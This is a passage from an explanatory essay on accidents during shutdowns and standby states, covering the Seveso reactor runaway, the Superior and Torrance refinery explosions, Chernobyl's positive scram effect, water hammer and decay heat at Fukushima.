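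The crew also had some reason to feel safe. Before the accident, chemists believed that the mixture would run away only above about 230°C, more than 70 degrees hotter than it was when the crew left. The crew had no experience of leaving the reactor in this condition. The Italian prosecutors claimed that nobody had ever done so before, and Hailwood reports that no one disputed the claim.

### Thermal runaway

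Many reactions, like the one in a hydrocracker, speed up as their own heat warms them. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) explains that thermal runaway can occur because the rate at which a reaction produces heat grows exponentially with temperature, while the rate at which the vessel can remove it grows only linearly.

Suppose that a reaction's heat output doubles with every 10°C, and that a cooling system at 100°C removes one kilowatt for each degree by which the mixture is hotter. These numbers are illustrative:

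| Temperature | Heat produced (kW) | Heat removed (kW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110°C | 5 | 10 |
| 120°C | 10 | 20 |
| 130°C | 20 | 30 |
| 140°C | 40 | 40 |
| 150°C | 80 | 50 |
| 160°C | 160 | 60 |

A mixture at 130°C cools down again. At 150°C it gets hotter, and the gap widens with every degree.

If the cooling fails, there is no safe temperature range, but the runaway can start very slowly. With the reaction rate doubling every 10°C, each ten-degree rise takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four hours, the next takes two and the one after that takes one, so the whole runaway takes about eight hours, and the temperature rises by less than ten degrees during the first half of that time. Someone who checks the thermometer early on may well conclude that the vessel is stable.

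### Why the batch did not wait until Monday

At first, laboratory work made the accident harder to explain. Cardillo summarizes two studies from 1982. At Hoffmann-La Roche, H. Künzi started the mixture at 160°C in a calorimeter that let no heat escape. It warmed by about 2°C in a day and about 10°C in four days. At Givaudan, C. Salomon estimated that a mixture at 160°C would need five to ten days to warm by 20°C. It would have had to start at 185–190°C to warm that much in seven or eight hours, about as long as the real batch took to burst out.

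Salomon's two estimates imply that the heating rate doubles roughly every five to eight degrees. They also imply that the crew's plan should have worked, because a batch at 158°C with no other source of heat would have been only a few degrees warmer when they came back on Monday morning. Something else must have heated at least part of the mixture, unless the real batch was more reactive than the laboratory ones.

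In 1981 the chemical engineer T. G. Theofanous proposed that the heat came from the reactor wall, an explanation Hailwood outlines. The batch filled only about a third of the reactor, to a depth of 1.25 metres. Steam in the outside coil heated the wall. The liquid kept the lower part fairly cool, but the upper part touched only vapour and reached about 300°C. While the stirrer ran, any heat radiated from the upper wall onto the liquid spread through more than five tonnes of mixture. Once the stirrer stopped, the heat stayed in a thin layer at the surface. Experiments indicated that the wall could heat such a layer to 220–230°C, hot enough to start the violent decomposition. If Salomon's trend holds at those temperatures, the reaction in the layer was hundreds or thousands of times faster than in the liquid below.

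The steam was hotter than it should have been. It came from a turbine's exhaust and was normally at about 190°C, but exhaust steam gets hotter when the turbine's load is low. Kobayashi and Tamura give a figure of 300°C during the stopping operation, citing a standard reference book. The load was low at the time, probably because the rest of the site was also closing for the weekend.

Cardillo describes later tests with more sensitive instruments, which revealed a previously unknown, weak heat-producing reaction beginning at 180°C. An instrument from 1970 had detected nothing below 230°C. The surface layer may therefore have needed to warm by only about 20 degrees to begin heating itself. It is less certain that the weak reaction could have caused the runaway alone, since Künzi's samples at 180°C warmed by only a degree or two and the effect died out within a day.

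Gustin rejects the hot wall as unnecessary. In his account, the leftover caustic soda reacted with the glycol to form sodium glycoxide, and removing the water promoted this reaction. The breakdown of glycoxide speeds itself up, so a batch can show little change for a long time before it runs away. He thinks this may have begun at 160–170°C. But in the laboratory he reports such a delayed start only at 190°C and above, and Künzi's mixture stayed at 160°C for four days without running away. Gustin would reply that the outcome depends on how much glycoxide the real batch contained, which nobody knows.

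Theofanous's explanation seems the better supported of the two, though the records are too poor to settle the question. Gustin complains that no precise drawing of the process is available, and that publications disagree about the reactor's temperature when the crew left it and about whether the steam valve leaked. Hailwood gives 158°C in one place and 185°C in another. The difference matters because Salomon estimates that a batch at 185°C could have heated itself in the time available without heat from the wall. In any of these versions, a large dose of cold water at 05:00 would very probably have prevented the accident.

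### What came out

At 12:37 the bursting disc gave way. This thin plate was designed to break at a set pressure, 3.8 bar in most accounts, to keep the reactor from exploding. HSE says ICMESA chose that setting to guard against excess pressure in the compressed air used to move materials. With a lower setting, the reactor would have vented earlier, at a less hazardous temperature. The disc's manufacturer had recommended a second vessel to catch toxic material, but ICMESA had not fitted one, so the contents went straight into the air for about 20 minutes.

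Two molecules of sodium trichlorophenate can join to form 2,3,7,8-tetrachlorodibenzo-p-dioxin (TCDD), usually called dioxin. Even normal batches contained up to about 10 parts per million of it, while Gustin puts the released material at 3,500 parts per million. Milnes had described the reaction in *Nature* five years before the accident, in *Formation of 2,3,7,8-tetrachlorodibenzodioxin* (1971). Cardillo cites a later statement by Jörg Sambeth, Givaudan's technical director at the time, that nobody had searched the literature while developing the process, so the managers did not know of earlier accidents elsewhere.

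ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, puts the amount of TCDD released at between 200 g and 40 kg. Gustin estimates about 2 kg, although his own concentration would give nearly 20 kg if the whole contents of the reactor escaped, as he says they did. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard reference work, gives only "a very small amount of TCDD". The European Commission's bulletin gives six tonnes, which can't be right, because the charge contained two tonnes of tetrachlorobenzene, enough to make only about 1.5 tonnes of TCDD even if all of it had reacted that way. Six tonnes is close to the weight of everything in the reactor that morning, so the bulletin's figure is probably for the whole mixture rather than the TCDD in it.

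The cloud contaminated about 1,800 hectares. The company told the authorities the next day that herbicide had escaped. It did not mention dioxin for ten days, although a laboratory of the parent company had found it after five. The first evacuation came about two weeks after the release, and 736 people eventually had to leave the most contaminated zone. HSE attributes no human deaths to the dioxin. Doctors diagnosed more than 250 cases of chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease, and 26 exposed pregnant women had abortions. About 80,000 animals died or were slaughtered. Kobayashi and Tamura count 220,000 people as injured, but ARIA gives this as the number exposed, which is much more plausible. ARIA adds that later studies have not firmly linked the release to all the suspected long-term illnesses.

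### Two places to stop

The ICMESA procedure in effect listed the conditions in which a crew could leave a batch unattended. The quenched batch is clearly a safe state. At 50–60°C, it is about 100 degrees cooler than the mixture the crew left, so the dangerous reactions would be thousands of times slower. The water also dilutes the caustic soda and absorbs a great deal of heat before it boils away. The batch can sit all weekend without stirring, electricity or supervision.

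The other end point, with no solvent removed, is harder to explain. Hailwood says only that a batch left as the instructions required would have been less sensitive to heat from the wall. Removing 15% of the glycol raises the share of leftover caustic soda by about half a percentage point, which can hardly make a safe mixture dangerous. The xylene may have mattered more, because it boils at about 140°C and, while any remains, its boiling carries heat away to the condenser. By Saturday morning the xylene was gone and the water had not yet been added, so the batch had neither to protect it.

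The crew could still have made the batch safe without finishing the distillation. Hailwood notes that operators could protect the glycol distillation by adding excess water, which would cool the mixture. Doing so early would presumably have made the remaining glycol harder to recover. The reactor had no automatic control, so the crew would have had to add the water themselves. A simple trip that cut the steam and the stirrer would have left the batch in the same state as the crew did, and a useful trip would also have had to open a water valve.

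A more recent accident in Japan shows the same weakness in a plant that did have an automatic shutdown. In April 2012, a failing steam supply forced Mitsui Chemicals to shut down a unit at its Iwakuni-Ohtake works. As Hailwood describes it, the interlock supplied nitrogen and emergency cooling water to the reactor, and the stirring continued. About 70 minutes later the temperature had not dropped, so the staff released the interlock to return to the normal cooling water. Releasing it also stopped the nitrogen and the stirring. The upper layer of liquid had no cooling coil and slowly heated up while the lower layer went on cooling. An hour and a half later the peroxide in the upper layer began to decompose faster, and the reactor burst, killing one person and injuring 21.

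Like batch processes, continuous units pass through dangerous periods between safe ones when they shut down, and a software task can have such periods between any two steps. For batch plants, Hailwood and Marsh recommend planning production so that each operation can reach a safe end in the time available. At ICMESA, the time to check this was Friday afternoon, before loading began, when the crew had about 14 hours until the end of the week's last shift.

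## Two refinery explosions during shutdown and standby

Unlike a batch process, a continuous refinery unit may run for four or five years before it is shut down for maintenance, so operators get little practice at stopping it. On 26 April 2018, the control board operator at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, was doing his first shutdown of the catalytic cracker. The cracker exploded about four hours after he cut off the oil. In Torrance, California, on 18 February 2015, another cracker exploded after nearly two days in standby.

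A fluid catalytic cracking (FCC) unit uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into gasoline and other light products. The powder flows like a liquid when gas passes through it, and it circulates constantly between two vessels. In the reactor, it cracks the oil and picks up a coating of carbon. In the regenerator, air from a blower burns the carbon off at about 700°C. The reactor side of the unit therefore contains flammable vapour, and the regenerator side contains air. The powder passes between them through slide valves, metal plates that slide across an opening and leak a little even when new and fully closed. The oil vapour flows from the reactor to the main column, a distillation tower, with no valve in between.

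*FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), shows how pressure keeps air in the regenerator apart from oil in the reactor. At Superior, the regenerator normally ran at 3 psi above the reactor, which alone would push air towards the oil. The tall column of powder above the valve under the reactor added about 9 psi in the opposite direction, leaving a net pressure of about 6 psi against the air. The circulating powder thus acts as a barrier. When it stops and drains away, its 9 psi is lost and the remaining 3 psi drives air through any gap in the valve, so the operators have to use steam as a barrier instead.

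### The shutdown sequence

Honeywell UOP, which licensed the Superior unit's design, describes the shutdown in its operating manual. In outline, the steps are:

1. Divert the oil from the reactor and increase the steam flowing into it.
2. Lower the regenerator's pressure until it is about 2 psi below the reactor's.
3. Feed a little gas that will not condense, such as natural gas, into the main column.
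4. Stop the compressors that draw gas from the main column, as the reactor stops producing it.
5. Close the slide valves and empty out the catalyst, while air cools the regenerator to about 150°C over several hours. Meanwhile, drain the main column and flush it with steam.
6. Insert a metal plate, called a blind, between the reactor and the main column.

After step 2, the reactor has the highest pressure in the system, so steam leaks out in both directions and neither air nor oil vapour can leak in. The gas in step 3 sweeps out any air, which would otherwise stay behind when the steam condenses. No solid, gas-tight barrier separates the two sides until step 6.

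### Superior, 2018

The board operator stopped the oil at about 05:40 and closed both slide valves within eight minutes. The control system still showed the valve under the reactor as 2% open, so two colleagues went out and tightened it by hand. By 06:16 the reactor's catalyst level instrument read zero. It could detect catalyst only when the level was more than 45 feet above the valve, so nobody knew how much catalyst was left. Five years of wear from the abrasive catalyst had made a hole in the valve, so tightening it could not stop the leak.

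The refinery's written procedure had step 2 backwards. It told operators to keep the regenerator's pressure a couple of pounds above the reactor's, and the board operator kept it between 3 and 10 psi above for most of the morning. He found an exact balance hard to hold and told investigators he would "rather err on the side of caution". He thought a larger difference was safer, but it pushed more air into the reactor.

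An older manual in the refinery's files said to keep the regenerator's pressure slightly above the reactor's until the catalyst had drained, and only then to reverse the pressures. The refinery's procedure resembles the first half of that instruction, which may be how the mistake arose. UOP's current manual gave the right pressures in its shutdown chapter but explained the reason only in its startup chapter, a gap much like the one at Seveso. Employees told the CSB that the steam was there to blow oil out of a pipe. The refinery had not given the procedure a technical review in at least 25 years.

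Air flowed through the worn valve into the reactor and on to the main column, where the steam condensed but the air remained a gas. Operators had stopped two of the three compressors, and the third pumped the air into the gas concentration unit, a group of vessels that separates light hydrocarbons. Before 08:00, the oxygen readings on four boilers elsewhere in the refinery rose from 3% to 6%, then returned to normal by 08:30. The boilers burned gas that came partly from this unit, so the rise may have been an early sign of the leak. From about 09:00, the outlet valve of the last vessel in the line stayed shut, so the air could not leave the unit.

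The gas could burn once it contained about 11% oxygen. The CSB calculated that the vessels would reach this level if only 0.2% of the air blown into the regenerator over the four hours got through, so even a new slide valve might not have been tight enough. If the pressures had not been reversed, the worn valve would have let steam into the regenerator, which is harmless. The hole made the accident worse, but the reversed pressures seem to be the more basic fault.

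Iron sulfide deposits inside the vessels, which can heat up by themselves when exposed to air, probably ignited the mixture. At 09:58 two vessels exploded. They were made of an old grade of steel that was brittle, and they shattered into about a hundred fragments that flew up to 1,200 feet. One fragment punctured an asphalt tank 200 feet away, and some 17,000 barrels of hot asphalt spread through the refinery. The asphalt caught fire at about noon, roughly when the crew had expected to insert the blind. Thirty-six workers sought medical attention, and the city evacuated more than 2,500 people. Nobody died, partly because many contractors were on a scheduled break in blast-resistant buildings. A tank of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid stood closer to the explosion than the asphalt tank, but no fragment damaged it.

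The operator had begun the morning by switching off the electrostatic precipitator, which cleans the exhaust gas with charged plates that can spark. Managers had insisted on this after the explosion at Torrance, where oil vapour had leaked into the air side and reached a precipitator. According to the CSB, the staff had learned from Torrance but did not see that air could also leak into the oil side.

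### Torrance, 2015

The Torrance cracker had an expander, a turbine that used the exhaust gas to help drive the air blower. On Monday 16 February, catalyst dust on its blades made it vibrate so badly that the control system tripped the unit into a standby state called Safe Park. According to CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), the slide valves closed, the oil feed and the blower stopped, and steam flowed into the reactor. Hydrocarbons kept circulating in the main column so that the unit could restart quickly. The precipitator also stayed on to comply with air pollution rules.

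Safe Park relied on two barriers. Catalyst was supposed to pile up on the closed valve under the reactor and plug it, and steam was supposed to keep the reactor's pressure above that of the main column. The first barrier failed within minutes because six years of use had worn away about 16 square inches of the valve, letting the catalyst fall through. ExxonMobil had classed the valve as safety-critical, but its routine test only moved the valve partway, which could not show whether it would seal. Any trip, even a spurious one, would have exposed the fault.

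The expander would not restart, so managers decided to open it up while the unit stayed in Safe Park. They reused a "Variance", a written exception to the refinery's isolation rules, from a similar job in 2012. On Wednesday morning, workers went to insert a blind at the expander's outlet and found steam pouring from the open joint. It had come from the reactor through the worn valve. The work continued, although one manager had written in meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?"

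To let the workers reach the joint, a supervisor had the steam flow to the reactor's inlet pipe cut from about 20,000 pounds an hour to 7,500. The Variance allowed as little as 2,000. An operator had asked whether the figure should be much higher, and his supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it. The CSB found that nobody had calculated it. A similar flow had been enough in 2012, when the catalyst plug held and the main column's pressure was about half as high. In 2015 a leaking heat exchanger let light hydrocarbons into the column, which raised its pressure.

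With less steam, the reactor's pressure fell below the column's. Hydrocarbons flowed back through the reactor, the worn valve and the idle regenerator towards the precipitator. A worker's personal gas alarm went off at 08:07, and several more went off at about 08:40. Operators raised the steam flow to 35,000 pounds an hour, but the vapour had already passed the valve. It exploded in the precipitator at 08:48. Four contractors were hurt as they fled and needed first aid, and a large piece of debris landed within a few feet of tanks containing hydrofluoric acid.

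The refinery had indirect evidence for each of the conditions that mattered:

| Condition | What the refinery relied on | Why it misled | A more direct check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalyst plugs the valve | The valve's position | A worn valve can be closed and still leak | Catalyst level above the valve |
| The reactor's pressure is above the column's | A minimum steam flow | The flow needed depends on leaks and on the column's pressure | The pressure difference itself |
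| No fuel is reaching the precipitator | Carbon monoxide detectors | The regenerator was too cool to burn the vapour and produce the gas | A hydrocarbon detector |

The last check may be hard to install, because the refinery's later owner understood that hydrocarbon detectors cannot work properly in such hot pipes. The other two checks need only ordinary pressure and level instruments.

### What a controlled shutdown needs

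CSB's safety digest on startups and shutdowns defines a startup as a planned series of steps that takes a process from rest to normal operation, and a shutdown as the reverse. The order of the steps matters because one step can remove a protection before another makes it unnecessary. Superior planned to neutralize the iron sulfide with chemicals after the blind was in place, which was sensible but left an ignition source in the vessels while pressure alone kept the air out. The crew therefore needed to establish the steam barrier before anything else, and to stop the last compressor once the reactor had stopped making gas.

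Before each step, the crew needs to verify a numerical condition, such as "reactor at least 2 psi above regenerator", which an operator can read from an instrument and see when it stops being true. Both accidents show that "valve closed" is a poor condition to rely on. The number also has to come from someone who knows its purpose, since Superior's written procedure specified a pressure difference too, but in the wrong direction.

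A crew cannot always go straight from one step to the next, so the sequence needs hold points where it is safe to wait. During the last hour at Superior, the operators were waiting for the regenerator to cool, and their screens showed nothing unusual while oxygen collected in the vessels. Safe Park was also a hold point, but it was the kind described in the IEC's note, safe "only so long as" something keeps controlling it. The Torrance refinery could have created a more durable hold point by installing a blind between the reactor and the main column before anyone opened the expander. The CSB says this could have stopped the backflow.

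The rule for aborting has to specify which state to move to, because stopping partway through a shutdown is unsafe. UOP told the CSB that operators who cannot hold the steam barrier should take emergency action. At Superior, stopping the last compressor would have kept air out of the vessels that exploded, though a flammable mixture could still have formed in the main column. At Torrance, the alternative was a full shutdown, but ExxonMobil had no written limit that required one. It kept the unit in Safe Park partly because restarting from there was quicker and partly because it believed a full shutdown might be more dangerous.

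An abort rule also has to act early enough. The CSB cites industry references indicating that a precipitator can hold ignition sources for hours after it is switched off, so switching it off when the gas alarms sounded might not have prevented the explosion. According to the CSB's follow-up, the refinery's later owner changed the logic so that the precipitator switches off when the main air blower stops. In 2015, that logic would have switched it off on Monday, nearly two days before the vapour arrived. The owner also wrote the refinery's first procedure for operating in Safe Park. The CSB recommended that ExxonMobil ensure all its US refineries had written procedures for every mode of their crackers, including standby. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) lists ExxonMobil's response as acceptable.

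Automation can do only part of this. The trip at Torrance carried out its first few actions correctly, but problems developed over the following two days. Superior had an automatic override that closed the slide valves if the pressure across them fell too low, but on the morning of the shutdown the valves were already closed as far as they would go. The CSB regards written procedures as weaker protection than engineered safeguards, but it accepts that operators must carry out much of an FCC shutdown themselves and recommends that they practice on simulators.

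### Half of all accidents?

Safety articles often say that about half of process accidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent operations. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018) attributes the figure to a 2010 study of refinery incidents, and Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'* says ExxonMobil led the study. The source appears to be Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a magazine article by two authors from ExxonMobil's chemical company. That article credits its chart of incidents to an earlier reference. The CSB's Superior report traces the figure to studies that I. M. Duguid published in 1998 and 2005.

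By Duguid's figure, about half of major incidents at refineries and petrochemical plants occurred during these transitions. A typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in them. If both numbers are right, a major incident is at least nine times as likely in an hour of transition as in an hour of normal running. AIChE's *Be Smart* (2020) repeats a separate claim that incidents are five times as likely during startup as in normal operation.

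The share depends heavily on what counts as a transition. Chemical Processing includes runaway reactions, emergency responses and losses of containment under "abnormal or unplanned operations". A definition that wide counts some accidents as transitions simply because they are accidents. The figure is also old, and newer data to check it are not readily available, according to LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents*, a blog post from an analyst firm.

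The figure does support training people for shutdowns and analysing their hazards separately. It could not have helped the managers at Torrance decide whether to shut down or stay in Safe Park, because the CSB's definition of transient operations covers both standby and shutdown. They needed to compare the risk of one full shutdown with the risk of another day in standby with a valve they knew was leaking.

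## Chernobyl, 1986: a shutdown system that could raise the power

The danger at Superior and Torrance built up over hours or days after the unit stopped normal operation, but at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine it took seconds. At 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button of Unit 4. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast, and within ten seconds the reactor was bursting.

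The emergency shutdown button drove absorber rods into the reactor, which is the standard way to stop one. In this design, the rods could increase the power for the first few seconds, a fault that engineers call the positive scram effect. Soviet engineers had measured this effect more than two years before the accident. Specialists still disagree about whether it started the fatal surge or added to one already under way.

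### Reactivity, rods and steam

In a reactor, each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The power is steady when k = 1 and rises when k > 1. Reactivity, defined as (k − 1)/k, measures how far k is from 1.

In this reactor, about 0.5% of the neutrons, a share written β, come out with a delay. The delay normally keeps changes in power slow enough to control. If reactivity rises above β, the chain reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

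The absorber rods contain boron, which lowers reactivity by capturing neutrons. Water also captures neutrons, but much more weakly. Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. When the water boils, the steam bubbles contain far fewer molecules to capture neutrons, so reactivity rises. More power makes more steam, which raises the power further. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reports that losing all the water would have added 4 to 5 β. On the night of the accident, the steam effect was stronger than the effects that normally oppose it.

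### How a rod could add reactivity

The core was 7 metres high and had 211 rods, most of which entered from above. A typical rod had a length of graphite, called the displacer, hanging below its absorber. Graphite captures fewer neutrons than water, so replacing water in the channel with graphite while the rod was up made the rod more effective when it came down. But the displacer was only 4.5 metres long. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

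When the rod moved down by 1.25 metres, the contents of its channel changed as follows:

| Section of the core, from the top | Rod fully withdrawn | After 1.25 m of travel | Reactivity in that section |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 1.25 m | Water | Absorber | Falls |
| Next 1.25 m | Graphite | Water | Falls slightly |
| Next 3.25 m | Graphite | Graphite | No change |
| Last 1.25 m | Water | Graphite | Rises |

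The rods moved at about 0.4 metres a second, so this took about three seconds. The absorber needed more than 14 seconds to reach the bottom section, and full insertion took 18. The rods were slow mainly because they fitted tightly in their channels and had to push through the water.

This could happen without any equipment failing. The system even followed the de-energize-to-trip convention, since a total loss of power to the plant would also drop the rods. The Japanese satellite Hitomi had a similar problem in 2016, when its safe mode fired thrusters that made it spin faster.

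### Why it depended on the state of the core

Adding an absorber at the top of the core should normally outweigh removing some water at the bottom, but it may not if the two ends behave like separate reactors. The RBMK core was so large that distant regions influenced each other only weakly. Before the accident, xenon, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, had built up in the middle. This left one power peak near the top and another near the bottom, and the chain reactions in the two halves ran almost independently.

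Suppose the upper half of the core produces 120 MW and the lower half 80 MW. The rods cause power to halve every second in the upper half and double every second in the lower half. After half a second, the total dips from 200 to 198 MW. After one second it is 220 MW, and after three seconds it is 655 MW, nearly all of it from the lower half. These numbers are illustrative, but the reactor's power recorder did show a small dip followed by a rise.

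In *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, Chan and Dastur (1989) calculated the effect for different vertical distributions of neutrons. The rods added reactivity when the distribution was concave, with a dip in the middle, and reduced it when the distribution was convex. The increase hardly varied over a wide range of concave shapes, so the result does not depend on the exact shape that night.

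Mercier, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, modelled a block of nine channels, seven with fuel and two with rods, repeated sideways without end. Without xenon, the rods' initial movement lowered k from 1.2509 to 1.2466, or by 0.34%. With heavy xenon in the upper half, it raised k from 1.2370 to 1.2419, or by 0.40%, which is most of β. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because only about one channel in nine held a rod in the real core, compared with two in the model, and the IAEA places the heaviest xenon in the middle.

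It also mattered how many rods were already in the core. A rod inserted by 1.25 metres or more has no water left below its displacer, and its absorber starts to work as soon as it moves. Operators tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the absorbing power still in the core as an equivalent number of standard rods. A Soviet commission led by N. A. Shteynberg, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, cites calculations made after the accident:

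| Margin | Effect of pressing the shutdown button |
| --- | --- |
| About 30 rods | A strong reduction in reactivity |
| About 15 rods | A reduction of less than β over the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | An increase during the first eight seconds |

The operating rules required an immediate shutdown if the margin fell to 15 rods. They described the margin as a way to keep the power evenly distributed, and did not mention that the shutdown system depended on it. The computer that calculated the margin took 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 metres from the control desk. An operator who found the margin far too low and pressed the shutdown button, as the rules required, could have caused the accident.

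### From the test to the alarms

The staff were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They planned to run the test with the reactor producing at least 700 MW of heat, compared with 3,200 MW at full power. But the grid controller asked them to keep supplying electricity, so the reactor spent much of 25 April at half power. Shortly after midnight its power fell unexpectedly to about 30 MW. Xenon builds up after such a fall, and the operators had to withdraw more rods to bring the reactor back to 200 MW.

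| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 01:22:30 | The computer stores data from which engineers later calculate a margin of 8 rods |
| 01:23:04 | The turbine's steam valves close, and four of the eight main pumps begin to slow down |
| 01:23:40 | The operator presses the shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms signal that the power is above 530 MW and rising too fast |
| 01:23:47 | Flow through the other four pumps drops by 40%, and pressure in the steam drums rises sharply |
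| 01:23:49 | An alarm signals rising pressure around the core, a sign of a burst fuel channel |

The operating log for 01:24 records severe shocks and the rods stopping before they reached the bottom. Estimates of the peak range from 140 to 400 times full power, according to an overview in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Steam lifted the 2,000-tonne slab above the reactor and tore the pipes apart. By the magazine's count, 31 people died from the explosion and its immediate effects.

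### Did the rods start the surge?

Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that an improbable series of violations by the operators had caused the accident, and did not mention the flaw in the rods. In their account, the slowing pumps let more water boil, the power rose, and the rise may have prompted the operator to press the button.

The recordings do not fit this account well. Shteynberg's commission found that the flow through the reactor fell by only 10–15% in the 35 seconds after the test began, and that the power did not rise before the operator pressed the button. It concluded that pressing the button initiated the accident, although it could not establish why he pressed it.

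Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had drawn up the test programme, was in the control room. In a 1995 article for Nuclear Engineering International, he wrote that the operator pressed the button in calm conditions because the work was finished. By his figures, the slowing pumps added about 0.024% of reactivity, roughly a twentieth of β, which the automatic controls could handle. He argued that cancelling the test at the last moment and shutting down would have had the same result. Dyatlov had spent nearly four years in prison over the accident, so he had reason to blame the design, but the commission's reading of the instruments supports his account of steady power.

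Dyatlov also recalled that operators had sometimes seen alarms for high and fast-rising power after earlier emergency shutdowns. They had dismissed the alarms as false because nobody could explain them. He thought the rods had caused real power surges.

The main calculations on the other side come from two Italian specialists. In *Time-Independent Neutronic Analysis of the Chernobyl Accident*, Landeyro and Buccafurni (1991) found that boiling in the fuel channels contributed the most reactivity and that the rods played "only a minor role". They had said in an earlier report, *Neutronic static analysis of Chernobyl accident* (Buccafurni and Landeyro, 1989), that boiling could be considered the cause. But their static calculations compare how much reactivity each change could add and cannot show which change came first. A small increase in reactivity from the rods could have set off a much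 larger one from steam.

The three seconds between the button and the alarms are harder to reconcile with Dyatlov's view. In *Sensitivity Study of the Positive Scram Effect*, D'Angelo (1997) simulated the rods' movement in three dimensions. He could not reproduce the alarms that soon with a power distribution like the one recorded before the test, but he could if the power had since shifted further towards the bottom of the core. In reply to an earlier version of this objection, Dyatlov said that the clock recorded whole seconds, so the real interval could have been almost four. That helps a little, but the power distribution may also have changed during the test, because extra boiling as the pumps slowed could have contributed to a shift without noticeably raising the total power.

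INSAG, the expert group that wrote the IAEA's report, took a middle position. It thought boiling had probably added some reactivity as the flow fell, and that the rods were probably "a decisive contributory factor". It added that the exact trigger "does not really matter", because the rods could have caused the accident and nobody had corrected them. Dyatlov objected that this still treated the rods as adding to an earlier surge, although no investigation had found a cause for one.

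The evidence seems to favour the rods as the trigger and boiling as the source of most of the reactivity. INSAG is right that the rods needed replacing in either case, but the trigger matters for judging the operators. If boiling had already started the surge, they pressed the button too late, but if the rods started it, there may have been no safe time to press it in the last hour. The commission thought that using the shutdown system would probably have damaged the core from about 00:30 onwards, though it wanted further studies to confirm this.

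### What engineers knew in 1983, and what they changed

In November and December 1983, start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4 revealed the positive scram effect. The organization responsible for the reactor's overall science warned that an emergency shutdown might add reactivity after the reactor's power had been reduced to half. The teams running the tests proposed limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely and redesigning the rods to remove the lower water column.

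The chief designer told every RBMK plant that he intended to allow no more than 150 fully withdrawn rods, with the rest at least half a metre into the core. Nobody put this limit into the operating rules. The limit was also too weak, since the commission calculated that it would have permitted a margin of only 3 to 5 rods. An earlier proposal, from 1977, would have pushed the short rods up from below during an emergency shutdown, putting absorbers in the part of the core where the power could rise. Most RBMK units, including Chernobyl 4, never adopted it.

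According to the IAEA, many people believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, but the commission described a way to reach them without breaking any rules. After an automatic power reduction from full power, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, xenon could have reduced the margin to below 15 rods in about an hour, and a shutdown at that point could have repeated the accident.

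After 1986, the plants first reset the upper stops so that the rods stayed 1.2 metres inside the core. They later installed rods with longer absorbers and no water column at the bottom. The time for full insertion fell from 18 seconds to 12, and a separate set of 24 fast rods could enter in under 2.5 seconds. The plants raised the margin at which operators must shut down the reactor from 15 rods to 30, and displayed the margin in the control room. They also added fixed absorbers and changed the fuel to weaken the effect of steam. These changes deal with the chain reaction, but fuel keeps producing heat after any shutdown, as it did in the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

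### A valve that closes too fast

The RBMK's rods were too slow, but a fast stop can also do damage. If water is flowing through a long pipe at 3 metres a second and an emergency valve at the far end slams shut, the water next to the valve stops first and the water behind runs into it. A wave of high pressure then travels back up the pipe, stopping the water as it passes.

The size of the surge follows from the momentum of the water. Let ρ be the water's density, v its speed, a the speed of the wave and A the cross-section of the pipe. In a time t, the wave stops a mass ρAat, which had momentum ρAatv. The extra pressure Δp supplies this change by pushing with a force ΔpA for the time t. Setting the two equal gives the Joukowsky relation:

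Δp = ρav

With a density of 1,000 kg per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,200 metres a second, the surge is 1,000 × 1,200 × 3 = 3.6 million pascals, or 36 bar. This adds to the normal pressure, so it could burst a pipe built for 20 bar.

The full surge occurs if the valve closes before the wave can travel to the other end of the pipe and back, which takes one second in a 600-metre pipe. If the valve closes steadily over ten seconds instead, the surge is roughly a tenth as large, or 3.6 bar. But about five seconds' worth of full flow passes through the valve as it closes, which matters if the valve is there to isolate a leak. The designer has to choose a closing time that limits the leak without damaging the pipe.

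## Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: the heat that remains after a reactor is shut down

When an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the emergency shutdown worked at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast. The three reactors that were running automatically inserted their control rods, which stopped the chain reaction. But the fuel kept producing heat and the plant had lost the means to remove it, so all three cores melted within four days.

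### Decay heat

When a uranium atom splits, most of the fragments are radioactive and release heat as they decay. A scram stops new fissions, but the fragments already in the fuel keep decaying. Some have half-lives of less than a second and others of decades, so the heat falls steeply at first and then very slowly.

The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner found a simple approximation in the 1940s. The fragments from one fission give off heat at a rate roughly proportional to s^(−1.2), where s is the number of seconds since the fission. If a reactor ran for T seconds and stopped t seconds ago, its most recent fissions are t seconds old and its oldest are t + T seconds old. Adding up the heat from all of them gives

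P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

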